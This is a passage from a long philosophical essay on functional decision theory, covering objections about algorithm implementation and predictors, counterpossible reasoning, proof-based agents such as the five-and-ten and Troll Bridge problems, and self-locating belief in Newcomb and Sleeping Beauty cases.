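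This seems to answer the minus-sign example, because the proof needs only a rule for translating between outputs, not a view about what the symbols mean. It works less well against another of MacAskill's objections, that under a sufficiently generous translation rule almost any physical process counts as running almost any algorithm. If some part of the US economy were isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the discussion of the critique, agrees that a good account must rule this out and calls it one of the main obstacles. He thinks we need such an account anyway, since anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also needs facts about which computations those are.

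A reader of the 2026 essay suggests that the philosopher David Chalmers has already provided an account of when a system implements a computation. On his account, the system's parts must be causally organised in the way the computation specifies. This excludes many far-fetched matches between systems and computations, and it would treat the two calculators as the same system with different labels.

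The essay also offers a paradox about someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now and defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma. If you defect too, as it seems you should, then the two of you have acted alike, so you are running the same algorithm and should cooperate. If you cooperate, you have acted differently, so you are running different algorithms and should defect. The paradox arises only if whether you run the same algorithm depends on what the two of you end up doing. If it depends on the procedure you each follow, then two people who follow the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs can't act differently, and your choice doesn't change which procedure either of you follows.

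### Predictors who use something else

Most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm. MacAskill imagines one predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and another who paints the clear box the agent's favourite colour, knowing the agent will struggle not to pick it up. Neither predictor needs to be very accurate to create a Newcomb problem. On the natural reading, FDT treats these predictions as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

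The nationality example doesn't separate the theories if the predictor goes only by nationality and the agent knows that she is Scottish. Her choice then tells her nothing more about the prediction, so EDT also recommends two-boxing, for the reason given by the tickle defence. To separate the theories, the example needs a predictor that uses a trait the agent doesn't know she has.

Demski accepts that an agent should two-box against some crude predictors, but thinks FDT can sometimes find that the prediction partly depends on the agent's choice. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If a Scot who read it had chosen differently, the others who read it might have too, which could slightly change what the predictor believes about Scots.

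The 2026 essay questions whether such claims have any content. Even a good predictor will probably use an algorithm that differs somewhat from the agent's. We then have to ask what the predictor's function would have returned if, impossibly, the agent's function had returned something else. The essay raises the same question about the author's brother and about two successive AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. It concludes that FDT gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

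This conclusion is too strong if the agent can prove a connection between two programs that differ in minor ways, such as the twins, which are written in different programming languages. But nobody has a proof connecting a human's decision with a psychologist's guess about it, so the objection still applies to predictors of that sort.

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes the right choice depend on tiny differences. In his example, a physical process influences both how people choose and whether the box is full. At first the process is as simple as a lesion, and FDT recommends two-boxing. The process then gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a person making predictions, and FDT recommends one-boxing. At some point, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

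Several defenders reply that every theory of this kind has such reversals. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch when a tiny change in price makes one cheaper. But the hotels are about equally good when she switches, so little is at stake. If subjunctive dependence is either wholly present or wholly absent, one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better.

The change is smoother if the agent is unsure whether the dependence is there. If the agent gives it probability *r*, one-boxing is better by

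*r* × $979,000 − (1 − *r*) × $1,000

This is positive once *r* exceeds about 0.1%. The agent then switches at a point where the two choices are equally good, as with the hotels. This reply assumes there is a fact for the agent to be unsure about, which MacAskill denies.

### Does FDT turn into a form of EDT?

Functional decision theorists could avoid these questions by interpreting the dependence statistically. The agent would ask what it should expect if it learned that its algorithm returns a certain act. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, a version of EDT that recommends whichever act one would have expected, at the start of time, to be best.

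In the essay's example, a gene is strongly correlated with two-boxing, and the predictor fills the box only for people without the gene. Learning that your algorithm returns "one box" would make you confident that you lack the gene, so you would one-box. But FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing here, because the gene isn't modelling your decision. The smoking lesion raises the same problem, because learning that your algorithm returns "smoke" would be evidence that you have the lesion.

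One could exclude the lesion, which is not an algorithm, by counting only statistical links to other algorithms. The essay's counterexample is a lesion that is harmless by itself. A separate algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, makes you less healthy and more likely to smoke. Smoking is now bad news about what an algorithm has done, so the revised theory recommends not smoking. A functional decision theorist will want to reply that this algorithm responds to the lesion and not to your decision. That is plausible, but it relies on the kind of dependence that the statistical reading was meant to replace.

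The charge is weaker for an agent that knows its own program and how common the gene is among those who run it. It would then learn nothing more about its own genes by discovering what the program returns. But few people know this much about themselves, and an ordinary evidential agent with the same knowledge would also two-box.

Defenders of FDT have partly anticipated the charge. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an "evidential version of FDT" that would use ordinary conditional probability on logical statements, if someone could define it for false ones. Demski reports that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, has so far produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT. It behaves more like FDT only in some problems. The charge therefore applies to the best-developed tools for making FDT precise, but it doesn't show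 that every way of making FDT precise must turn it into EDT.

### Do causal graphs have the same problem?

MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals. Demski replies that CDT has the same problem, because a CDT agent also starts with a graph that the theory doesn't supply. Others made a similar reply to the 2026 essay, adding that Pearl's definition of causation is somewhat circular. That definition explains causes by what would happen under an intervention, and it is hard to define an intervention without mentioning causes.

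Demski doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which cooperates whenever the robot does. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers and have no effect on each other.

These replies show that FDT is not the only theory to take its graph for granted, but the two theories' graphs can't be tested in the same way. A researcher can test whether a drug works by tossing a coin to decide who receives it, but she can't use a coin toss to decide what a fixed function returns for a fixed input. She could replace the agent's program and see whether the prediction changed, but that would only test the effect of running a different program.

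Some functional decision theorists are trying to fill the gap. *Operationalizing FDT* asks how to define Pearl's operation on a "logical causal graph" and what logical causality might be. According to one loose proposal, two mathematical facts depend on each other if a proof of one would help prove the other. This fits the case of the twins in their red and blue rooms, but it fits less well where a proof of one fact makes another less likely. It also doesn't obviously give the graph's arrows a direction.

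### Making the dependence an input

Another option is to state the relations between agents explicitly as part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does this for games between learning agents. Each agent predicts its own acts as well as everything else, so its beliefs about what it will do can be connected to its beliefs about what similar agents will do.

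An "embedded equilibrium" depends on two inputs that all the agents know. The first is a set of allowed universes, each of which specifies how every agent and the environment behave. For example, the set might contain only universes where two players act alike because they share genes or were made from the same program. The second is a probability distribution *q* over the allowed universes. The agents' policies are in equilibrium if the universe they produce is allowed and no agent expects to do better by changing its policy.

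To work out what it should expect after a change, an agent mixes a small amount of *q* into the true distribution *v*:

(1 − ε)*v* + ε*q*

The agent conditions this mixture on the act it is considering and lets ε shrink towards zero. In the limit, *v* determines the answer if the act has positive probability under *v*, and *q* determines it if the agent is certain not to perform the act.

Suppose that both twins in the prisoner's dilemma are certain to cooperate, and that the mixture gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. Given that one twin defects, the probability that the other defects is ε/ε, or 1, however small ε is. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 and cooperating is worth $1,000,000, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the other twin instead cooperates regardless under *q*, defecting is worth $1,001,000 and mutual cooperation is not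 an equilibrium. With inputs of this second kind, the definition includes the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others are doing.

This avoids supposing anything mathematically impossible. An agent that considers an act it is certain not to perform concludes that it would be living in a different allowed universe. Meulemans and colleagues call this reasoning evidential, because the connection between the twins is informational, not causal.

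They also show how agents might learn that they are alike. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reputation to protect. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy of it, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn at random. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would go on defecting forever against a defector. If α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), the agents eventually cooperate and keep cooperating. For example, if *m* is 25%, α must be above 20%. If α is too low, they defect forever. Even when α is high enough, they may defect at first, but each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, and they start cooperating once each thinks the other is probably a copy.

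The paper favours a high α because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But once the agents settle on cooperation, they never find out what would have happened if one had defected. In a more general version of the game, an agent can reach the same cooperative outcome by wrongly believing that its act causes the other's, much as Demski's robot might, and the agents' experience fits that belief as well as it fits the belief that they are identical.

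In the smoking lesion problem, someone would still have to decide what to include in *q*. The agent conditions on its acts, so it will refrain from smoking if the allowed universes link smoking to the lesion. To get FDT's verdict, whoever specifies *q* would have to include the connection between an agent and its twin but leave out the one between an agent and its lesion.

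## Can a supposition that contradicts mathematics have definite consequences?

An FDT robot whose function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem must suppose, when it considers two-boxing, that the function returns "two boxes". In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, anyone who accepts both statements can prove anything:

1. The function returns "one box". This is a mathematical fact.
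2. The function returns "two boxes", so it doesn't return "one box". This is the supposition.
3. Either the function returns "one box" or the opaque box contains a round square. This follows from step 1, because an either/or statement is true if one half is.
4. The opaque box contains a round square, because step 2 rules out the other half of step 3.

The same steps would prove that the box holds $1,000,000 and that it is empty. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If it applies to the robot's supposition, two-boxing implies every outcome and so has no definite expected utility.

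Schwarz argues that FDT fails if suppositions work this way, and that mathematical practice suggests they do. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result, so a prime is missing from the list. Mathematicians accept each "if there were a largest prime" conditional in this proof, even when it ends in a contradiction. A functional decision theorist can answer that mathematicians stop there, and don't go on to conclude that if there were a largest prime, the opaque box would be full. So people use impossible suppositions selectively, but the proof gives an agent no rule for choosing which consequences to accept.

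### Is ignorance enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.) They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. People answer such questions fairly well without a theory.

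Until recently, mathematicians could explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, were false, without knowing whether that was possible. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the AI model Claude, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Anyone who now supposes that the hypothesis is false supposes something known to be impossible.

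Some counterpossibles still seem acceptable after such a discovery. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example that the internet's encryption would fail if P = NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems we could still say this after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But formal logic would then give us no reason to prefer this conditional to any other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

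An FDT agent can be in the same position as a mathematician after the proof. If it knows that it follows FDT, it can work out that it will one-box, but it still has to compare one-boxing with two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* accepts this. On its account, a different output is already logically impossible before the agent chooses, even though it may seem conceptually possible to the agent, so supposing it then is not really different from supposing it after the choice. The paper treats such reasoning as a conceptual tool, in the hope that we can still work out what follows from the impossible claim.

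Even an agent that doesn't know its output has to decide what else to change when it supposes a particular one. Schwarz considers an agent whose function returns one act in one problem and a different act in a second, and asks whether the agent can suppose a different output in the first problem while holding fixed its output in the second. If it can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different situation.

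### Trivial truths and impossible worlds

If the "if" clause of a counterfactual is impossible, Stalnaker and Lewis have no nearest possible world in which to check its "then" clause, so nothing can make the conditional false and it counts as true. Philosophers call the view that all counterpossibles are true vacuism. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate it with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible:

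- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

Vacuism implies that both are true, but most people would accept only the one about surprise. Timothy Williamson (not Sandgren's co-author) defends vacuism because it preserves a stronger logic. Huang and Wen reply that it leaves us unable to tell a serious hypothesis from an absurd one. Vacuism would be disastrous for FDT, because it implies that every act the agent doesn't choose would lead to every payoff.

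The main alternative uses impossible worlds, which Williamson and Sandgren also used to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Daniel Nolan proposed that any possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. Ordinary counterfactuals then work as before, and impossible worlds matter only when the "if" clause is impossible. In some of these worlds Hobbes squares the circle and the children stay sick, so the conditional about them can be false.

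Appealing to impossible worlds allows FDT's verdicts but does not justify them. In some impossible worlds the robot's function returns "two boxes" and the predictor foresees it, and in others she still predicts one-boxing. FDT's verdicts require the worlds where she foresees it to be nearer to the actual world, and this requirement needs a justification.

Huang and Wen add a distinction between kinds of impossibility. Many philosophers think that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, yet it seems right to say that if gold had atomic number 50, it would be a metal. If we treat all impossible worlds as places where logic may fail, we can't rely on ordinary inferences about chemistry to reach this conclusion. Huang and Wen therefore divide worlds into those that obey classical logic and "anti-logical" worlds that need not. A world where gold has atomic number 50 violates the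 nature of gold but obeys classical logic, so we can reason about it in the usual way. For suppositions that contradict logic, an extension of their system requires that there always be some world at which to evaluate the conditional, which stops it from being trivially true.

A false claim about a function's output is hard to place on either side of this division. If worlds that obey logic may break the rules of arithmetic, the robot can suppose that its function returns "two boxes" and still reason classically, but some rule of arithmetic has to fail and the system doesn't determine which. If the rules of arithmetic count as part of logic, the robot has to consider anti-logical worlds, where any collection of statements can be true together and ordinary inference is unreliable.

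### Does the agent have to suppose something impossible?

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents can avoid the problem because phrases like "the robot's decision function" are ambiguous. A simpler example is "the number of planets". It can mean the number eight, which could not have been odd, or however many planets there are, which could have been odd because there could have been seven. Similarly, "the robot's decision function" can mean the particular function that the robot computes, which could not have returned "two boxes", or whichever function it computes, which could have returned "two boxes" because the robot could have computed a different function.

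The supposition can be read de re, as about a particular function, or de dicto, as about whichever function fits the description. Yudkowsky and Soares use the de re reading, which makes the supposition impossible. Kocurek thinks the de dicto reading is enough for FDT's main verdicts: one-boxing, smoking in the lesion problem and staying in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", since such agents could certainly exist.

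On Kocurek's account, the two readings differ unless the agent is certain which function it computes and remains certain whatever output it supposes. Few people know themselves that well, although someone might after years of therapy or invasive brain scans. A decision theorist could also become so convinced by a theory that she was certain she would use it whatever it recommended. The assumption is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and researchers originally developed FDT for such agents.

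The de dicto reading is harder to apply to the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the robot had computed a different function, a twin copied from the same original would probably have computed that function too. But an independently built twin, like the alien calculator in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, would still have computed the old one. FDT is supposed to recommend cooperating with both twins.

Kocurek answers another of Schwarz's objections, which concerns agents that do know their own function. When such an agent supposes that its function returns "two boxes", it presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise it could hardly calculate anything. But basic arithmetic entails that the function returns "one box". The rules of probability require an agent to be certain of whatever follows from its certainties, so the agent's probabilities are incoherent. This also casts doubt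 on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem extends to FDT, because the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent's probabilities coherent.

Kocurek replies that the objection confuses the agent's language with the theorist's. Some logicians, called intuitionists, don't accept that "A or not A" always holds. An intuitionist may therefore give it a probability below 1, as she uses "or" and "not". A classical theorist can still describe her probabilities using his own "or" and "not", and under that description they will obey the usual rules. Similarly, an agent that supposes a contradiction can be certain of both "A" and "not A" in its own language without breaking the rules in the theorist's, because the agent's "not" has changed meaning.

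On this view, supposing the impossible means reinterpreting one's words. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for interpretations that make its "if" clause true and checks whether the "then" clause is true under them. Kocurek admits that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, so part of the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which ways of supposing yield the most utility in typical situations.

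This seems to answer the objection about incoherent probabilities, but it doesn't determine what the robot's probabilities should be. The robot needs a reason to think that the opaque box would probably be empty if its function returned "two boxes", but it can find interpretations on which the box is full.

### Two attempts at a formal definition

Soares and Fallenstein tried to define the supposition directly. They worked with updateless decision theory (UDT), a predecessor of FDT that also evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's algorithm gives a different output.

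Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt uses a "logical graph" like FDT's. They found it hard to say how to construct the graph from an accurate description of the world, which is in terms of transistors rather than algorithms. Finding exact copies of the agent would not be enough. If an opponent matches the agent's act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Other algorithms may be related to the agent's without referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for how a change in one would affect the others.

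Their second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The whole environment is a program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), and returns an outcome. The procedure for finding the best act is as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the acts in order. For each act, check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A() returns this act, then E() returns this outcome".
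3. Choose the first act for which there is a proof. If no act has one, move on to the next outcome.

In their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 3 if it defects and its twin cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. The procedure first looks for a proof that some action yields 3. It finds none, because the twin always acts as the agent does, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. It then looks for a proof that some action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and chooses to cooperate. Nobody has to locate the twin in advance, because the proof takes account of every copy of A() inside E().

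No computer could run this procedure, because it has to determine whether a proof exists even when searching for one would never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want a definition of the best act and not a practical method. They see a more serious limitation in environments that involve chance, or other agents searching for proofs about what UDT will do, because there may be no proof of what any act leads to.

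Explosion also returns, because the "if" in these proofs is a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Suppose A() is a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. Peano arithmetic proves that A() doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if A() returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it selects Med as the best act because A() provably doesn't return Med.

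The procedure does better when A() is the procedure itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure would not choose some act. It would then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. The procedure would have to choose either that act, which would make the original proof wrong, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, either the procedure finds an act that really leads to the best outcome, or no proof rules out any act and the conditionals the procedure finds are genuine.

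Soares and Fallenstein remain troubled by the program that always returns Low, and in their longer paper they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. One could say that such a program has no choice to evaluate, but a complete theory would have to specify where choice begins.

They also describe a game in which the proofs are genuine but the result is still uncomfortable. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, so it ends up with less money than the human because it is better at predicting.

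### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that use a different search can be misled by proofs about themselves. The standard example is Demski and Garrabrant's choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks sensible, but consider the following statement, S:

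*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

Someone who knows the agent's program can reason like this:

1. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves S.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
3. It therefore gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because a material conditional with a false "if" clause is true.
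5. So if Peano arithmetic proves S, then S is true.

This reasoning can take place within Peano arithmetic. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. So there is a proof of S, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

None of these steps is a mistake. S is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof spurious because it supports a conditional that leads the agent to the wrong choice. The agent would have got $10 if it had taken the $10. Its conclusion is self-fulfilling, as was the evidential agent's near-certainty that it would take $1 instead of $100.

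Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this trap because it starts with the best outcome and checks whether either act provably yields $10. Taking the $10 does, by the rules of the problem. A proof that taking the $5 yields $10 would have to show that the agent won't take the $5, but finding that proof could make the agent take the $5.

### The chicken rule and Troll Bridge

Another remedy is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act immediately. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent can't find such a proof, because it would then perform the act and make the proof's conclusion false. The rule therefore keeps the agent from knowing in advance what it will do.

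With the rule in place, the five-and-ten argument fails at step 2. A proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might first find a proof that it won't take the $10, in which case the rule makes it take the $10. Peano arithmetic could rule this out only by proving its own consistency, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that it can't prove this if it is consistent.

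The Troll Bridge problem turns this remaining uncertainty about consistency against the agent. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent follows the chicken rule, and otherwise crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing is worth more than staying. It can reason as follows:

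1. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Now suppose that the agent crosses. It must have found either a proof that it wouldn't cross or a proof that crossing is worth more than staying.
3. If it found a proof that it wouldn't cross, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It also proves that the agent crosses, because it proves the result of any computation that finishes.
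4. If it found a proof that crossing is worth more than staying, that proof and the assumption in step 1 together show that the agent doesn't cross. Peano arithmetic again proves both that it crosses and that it doesn't.
5. Either way, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

So if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10. The agent finds the proof and does not cross.

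Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if they are right, the agent could have crossed safely. It stayed because it treated its own crossing as a sign that arithmetic is inconsistent. Similarly, the evidential agent believes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck it. Both agents ask what would explain a surprising act, when they need to know what difference the act would make.

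Giving the agent probabilities for unproved mathematical claims doesn't automatically help. Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on the algorithm's output would bring back EDT's difficulties with acts of probability zero. Abram Demski thinks that conditional probabilities calculated as ratios of unconditional probabilities behave too much like material conditionals to solve Troll Bridge. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did, so that the agent could believe crossing would be safe despite the proof. But the agent would then need a reason for this belief other than the proofs that were supposed to provide its reasons.

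### Counterfactual nonrealism

Jessica Taylor has proposed that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, called counterfactual nonrealism, there is only the sequence of acts the agent performs and observations it makes. But while the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what necessarily follows if it performs each act. It then chooses the act with the best guaranteed expected utility.

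In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a robot can prove that if it cooperates its twin cooperates, and that if it defects its twin defects. These two conditionals are enough for it to prefer cooperating. Once it knows that it has cooperated, "if I defect, I get a billion dollars" is also true as a material conditional, as is every other conditional that begins "if I defect". The conditionals therefore help the robot only while it doesn't know its choice. On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with unproved conjectures is exact, but FDT can't evaluate an output that the agent already knows it won't produce, which it was meant to do.

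Taylor sees a drawback in the view's dependence on each agent's ignorance. Someone who watches an agent take the $5 may want to say it should have taken the $10. But the observer knows that the agent didn't take the $10, so for her every conditional about taking it is true, including the one that led the agent to take the $5. An agent with more computing power may likewise see only one possible act where a weaker agent sees two, which makes it hard for either to judge the other's choice. Partly for this reason, Taylor came to prefer the idea that an agent that acted otherwise would have had different source code. Nonrealism also doesn't by itself protect an agent against spurious proofs, so the agent still needs something like the chicken rule and still has to deal with Troll Bridge.

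Demski raises a further objection, called the happy dance problem, about agents that choose how to respond to an observation before making it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will see an empty box, and a 10% chance that it would dance if it did. The conditional "if I see an empty box, I dance" is true in the 50% of cases where the box isn't empty and in the 5% where it is empty and the agent dances. If the agent conditions on this being true, the chance of an empty box falls from 50% to 5/55, or about 9%. Planning to dance at the bad news of an empty box seems to make an empty box less likely, although dancing has no effect on the box.

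Taylor answers that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have accounted for what it has seen. If it knows the box is empty, the conditional is true only if it dances, and the illusion disappears. Demski agrees that this works for an agent that decides after looking, but an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can't use this answer.

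## Can an agent suppose instead that it may be the prediction?

A robot that knows its program's output, the laws of nature and the whole history of the world may still not know which part of that world it is. Lewis illustrated this with a story about two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on self-locating beliefs. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a robot in Newcomb's problem may know that the original and the predictor's copy will both take one box, but not know which of them it is.

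Several people have argued that this kind of ignorance gives a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. People can base a choice on anything in their heads. Someone at the boxes might remember a summer camp, a counsellor and a forbidden candy bar, count the letters in their names, and open one box because the total is odd. To predict her reliably, the predictor would have to predict all of that too, which Aaronson thinks amounts to running another copy of her. If so, she can't tell whether she is the person at the boxes or the copy, because the copy does whatever she does to check, such as pinching herself.

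Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had the same idea independently, and complains that philosophers overlooked the question of how the predictor could be so accurate. He thinks the only plausible way is to measure the agent's brain and simulate it, which is far beyond present technology and may be physically impossible. On a functionalist view of the mind, anything that carries out the right processes is conscious, so the simulation would be conscious and the agent can't know that she isn't the simulation. The predictor could still make occasional mistakes, for example if a careless assistant put the wrong amount in the box after an accurate simulation. Such mistakes have nothing to do with how the agent thinks, so they give her no reason to expect to outwit the predictor.

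If the agent is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, through ordinary causation that runs forwards in time. She won't collect the money herself, so the argument requires her to care about what the person at the boxes gets. Neal supposes that she sympathises with that person, or always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson stipulates that her goal is to maximise the earnings of her real-world self.

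Cooper and colleagues work out what follows for a causal agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is at the real boxes, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. Since the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing comes out ahead by half of $999,000, or $499,500.

The agent needn't be nearly so unsure. One-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

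The dominance argument for two-boxing fails here on the causal theorist's own terms, because the simulation's act influences whether the box is full. Neal makes a similar point about Nozick's argument that a friend who could see into both boxes would certainly advise taking both. An agent inside a simulation may have no such friend, and a friend who understood the situation would tell her to take only one.

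### One effect at a time

FDT also recommends one-boxing, but an FDT agent supposes something different when it considers taking both boxes. In one version of the problem, the predictor always runs one exact simulation and fills the box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. An FDT agent supposes that its function returns "two boxes", so the simulation and the agent at the boxes both take two, and the payoff is $1,000. An agent that thinks it may be the simulation supposes only that this instance, whichever it is, takes two boxes, while the other instance does what the agent already expected. As Cooper and colleagues point out, such an agent can influence the physical choice or the prediction, but never both.

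With equal credence in the two possibilities, the agent values its acts like this:

| | Agent expects to one-box | Agent expects to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| This instance one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| This instance two-boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

Suppose an agent expects to one-box and considers two-boxing. If it is the simulation, the opaque box will be empty, and the agent at the boxes will take only that box and get nothing. If it is at the boxes, it will get $1,001,000. The average is $500,500. One-boxing is better by $499,500 whether the agent expects to one-box or two-box, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing isn't. For FDT the difference is $999,000, twice as much, because an FDT agent counts the effects of both instances at once.

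The self-locating agent can imagine a transistor misfiring in just one of the two computers, so it doesn't have to suppose any false arithmetic. It also doesn't matter, as it would on Taylor's nonrealist account, whether the agent already knows its program's output.

As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the causal agent gives weight to cases where exact copies act differently. The $500,500 is calculated from payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, which no one will ever receive. This is less of a problem here than it was for the twins, because the calculation favors the choice that pays $1,000,000.

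Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. They reason that whether an agent should count something as a possible self depends only on its behaviour or function, so a prediction that always matches the agent's choice would qualify. This is a much bolder claim than Neal's, which relies on the simulation being conscious.

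### Sleeping Beauty and a less reliable predictor

An even split seems natural when the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, but how confident the agent should be is less clear when she sometimes runs none. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who fills the opaque box with probability 75% if the agent one-boxes and 25% if it two-boxes. She could do this by tossing a fair coin. On heads, she ignores the agent and decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, and it can't tell these occasions apart.

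This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. Beauty knows the arrangement, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

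Halfers, including Lewis, answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking up. Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3 because, if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of the awakenings would be in runs where the coin landed heads. The usual rule for revising beliefs, which is to condition on what one learns, doesn't settle the dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no one who follows that rule can stop being certain of something, so the rule can't describe even someone who is certain that it isn't yet noon and grows less certain as time passes.

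Neal defends thirding by imagining a prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands and, as with Beauty, make him forget Monday. Suppose he wakes and finds Beauty awake. This was certain to happen if the coin landed tails but had only a half chance if it landed heads, so he should be 1/3 confident of heads. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so it is hard to see why she should disagree.

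In Neal's other example, which involves no drugs, a sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two, with women who live in two different ports. On heads, he has his only child in whichever port comes first in a guidebook he has never opened. A child of his who knows this but hasn't seen the guidebook should reason that its birth was certain on tails and had a 1/2 chance on heads, so it should be 1/3 confident of being an only child. I find it hard to name a relevant difference between this child and Beauty.

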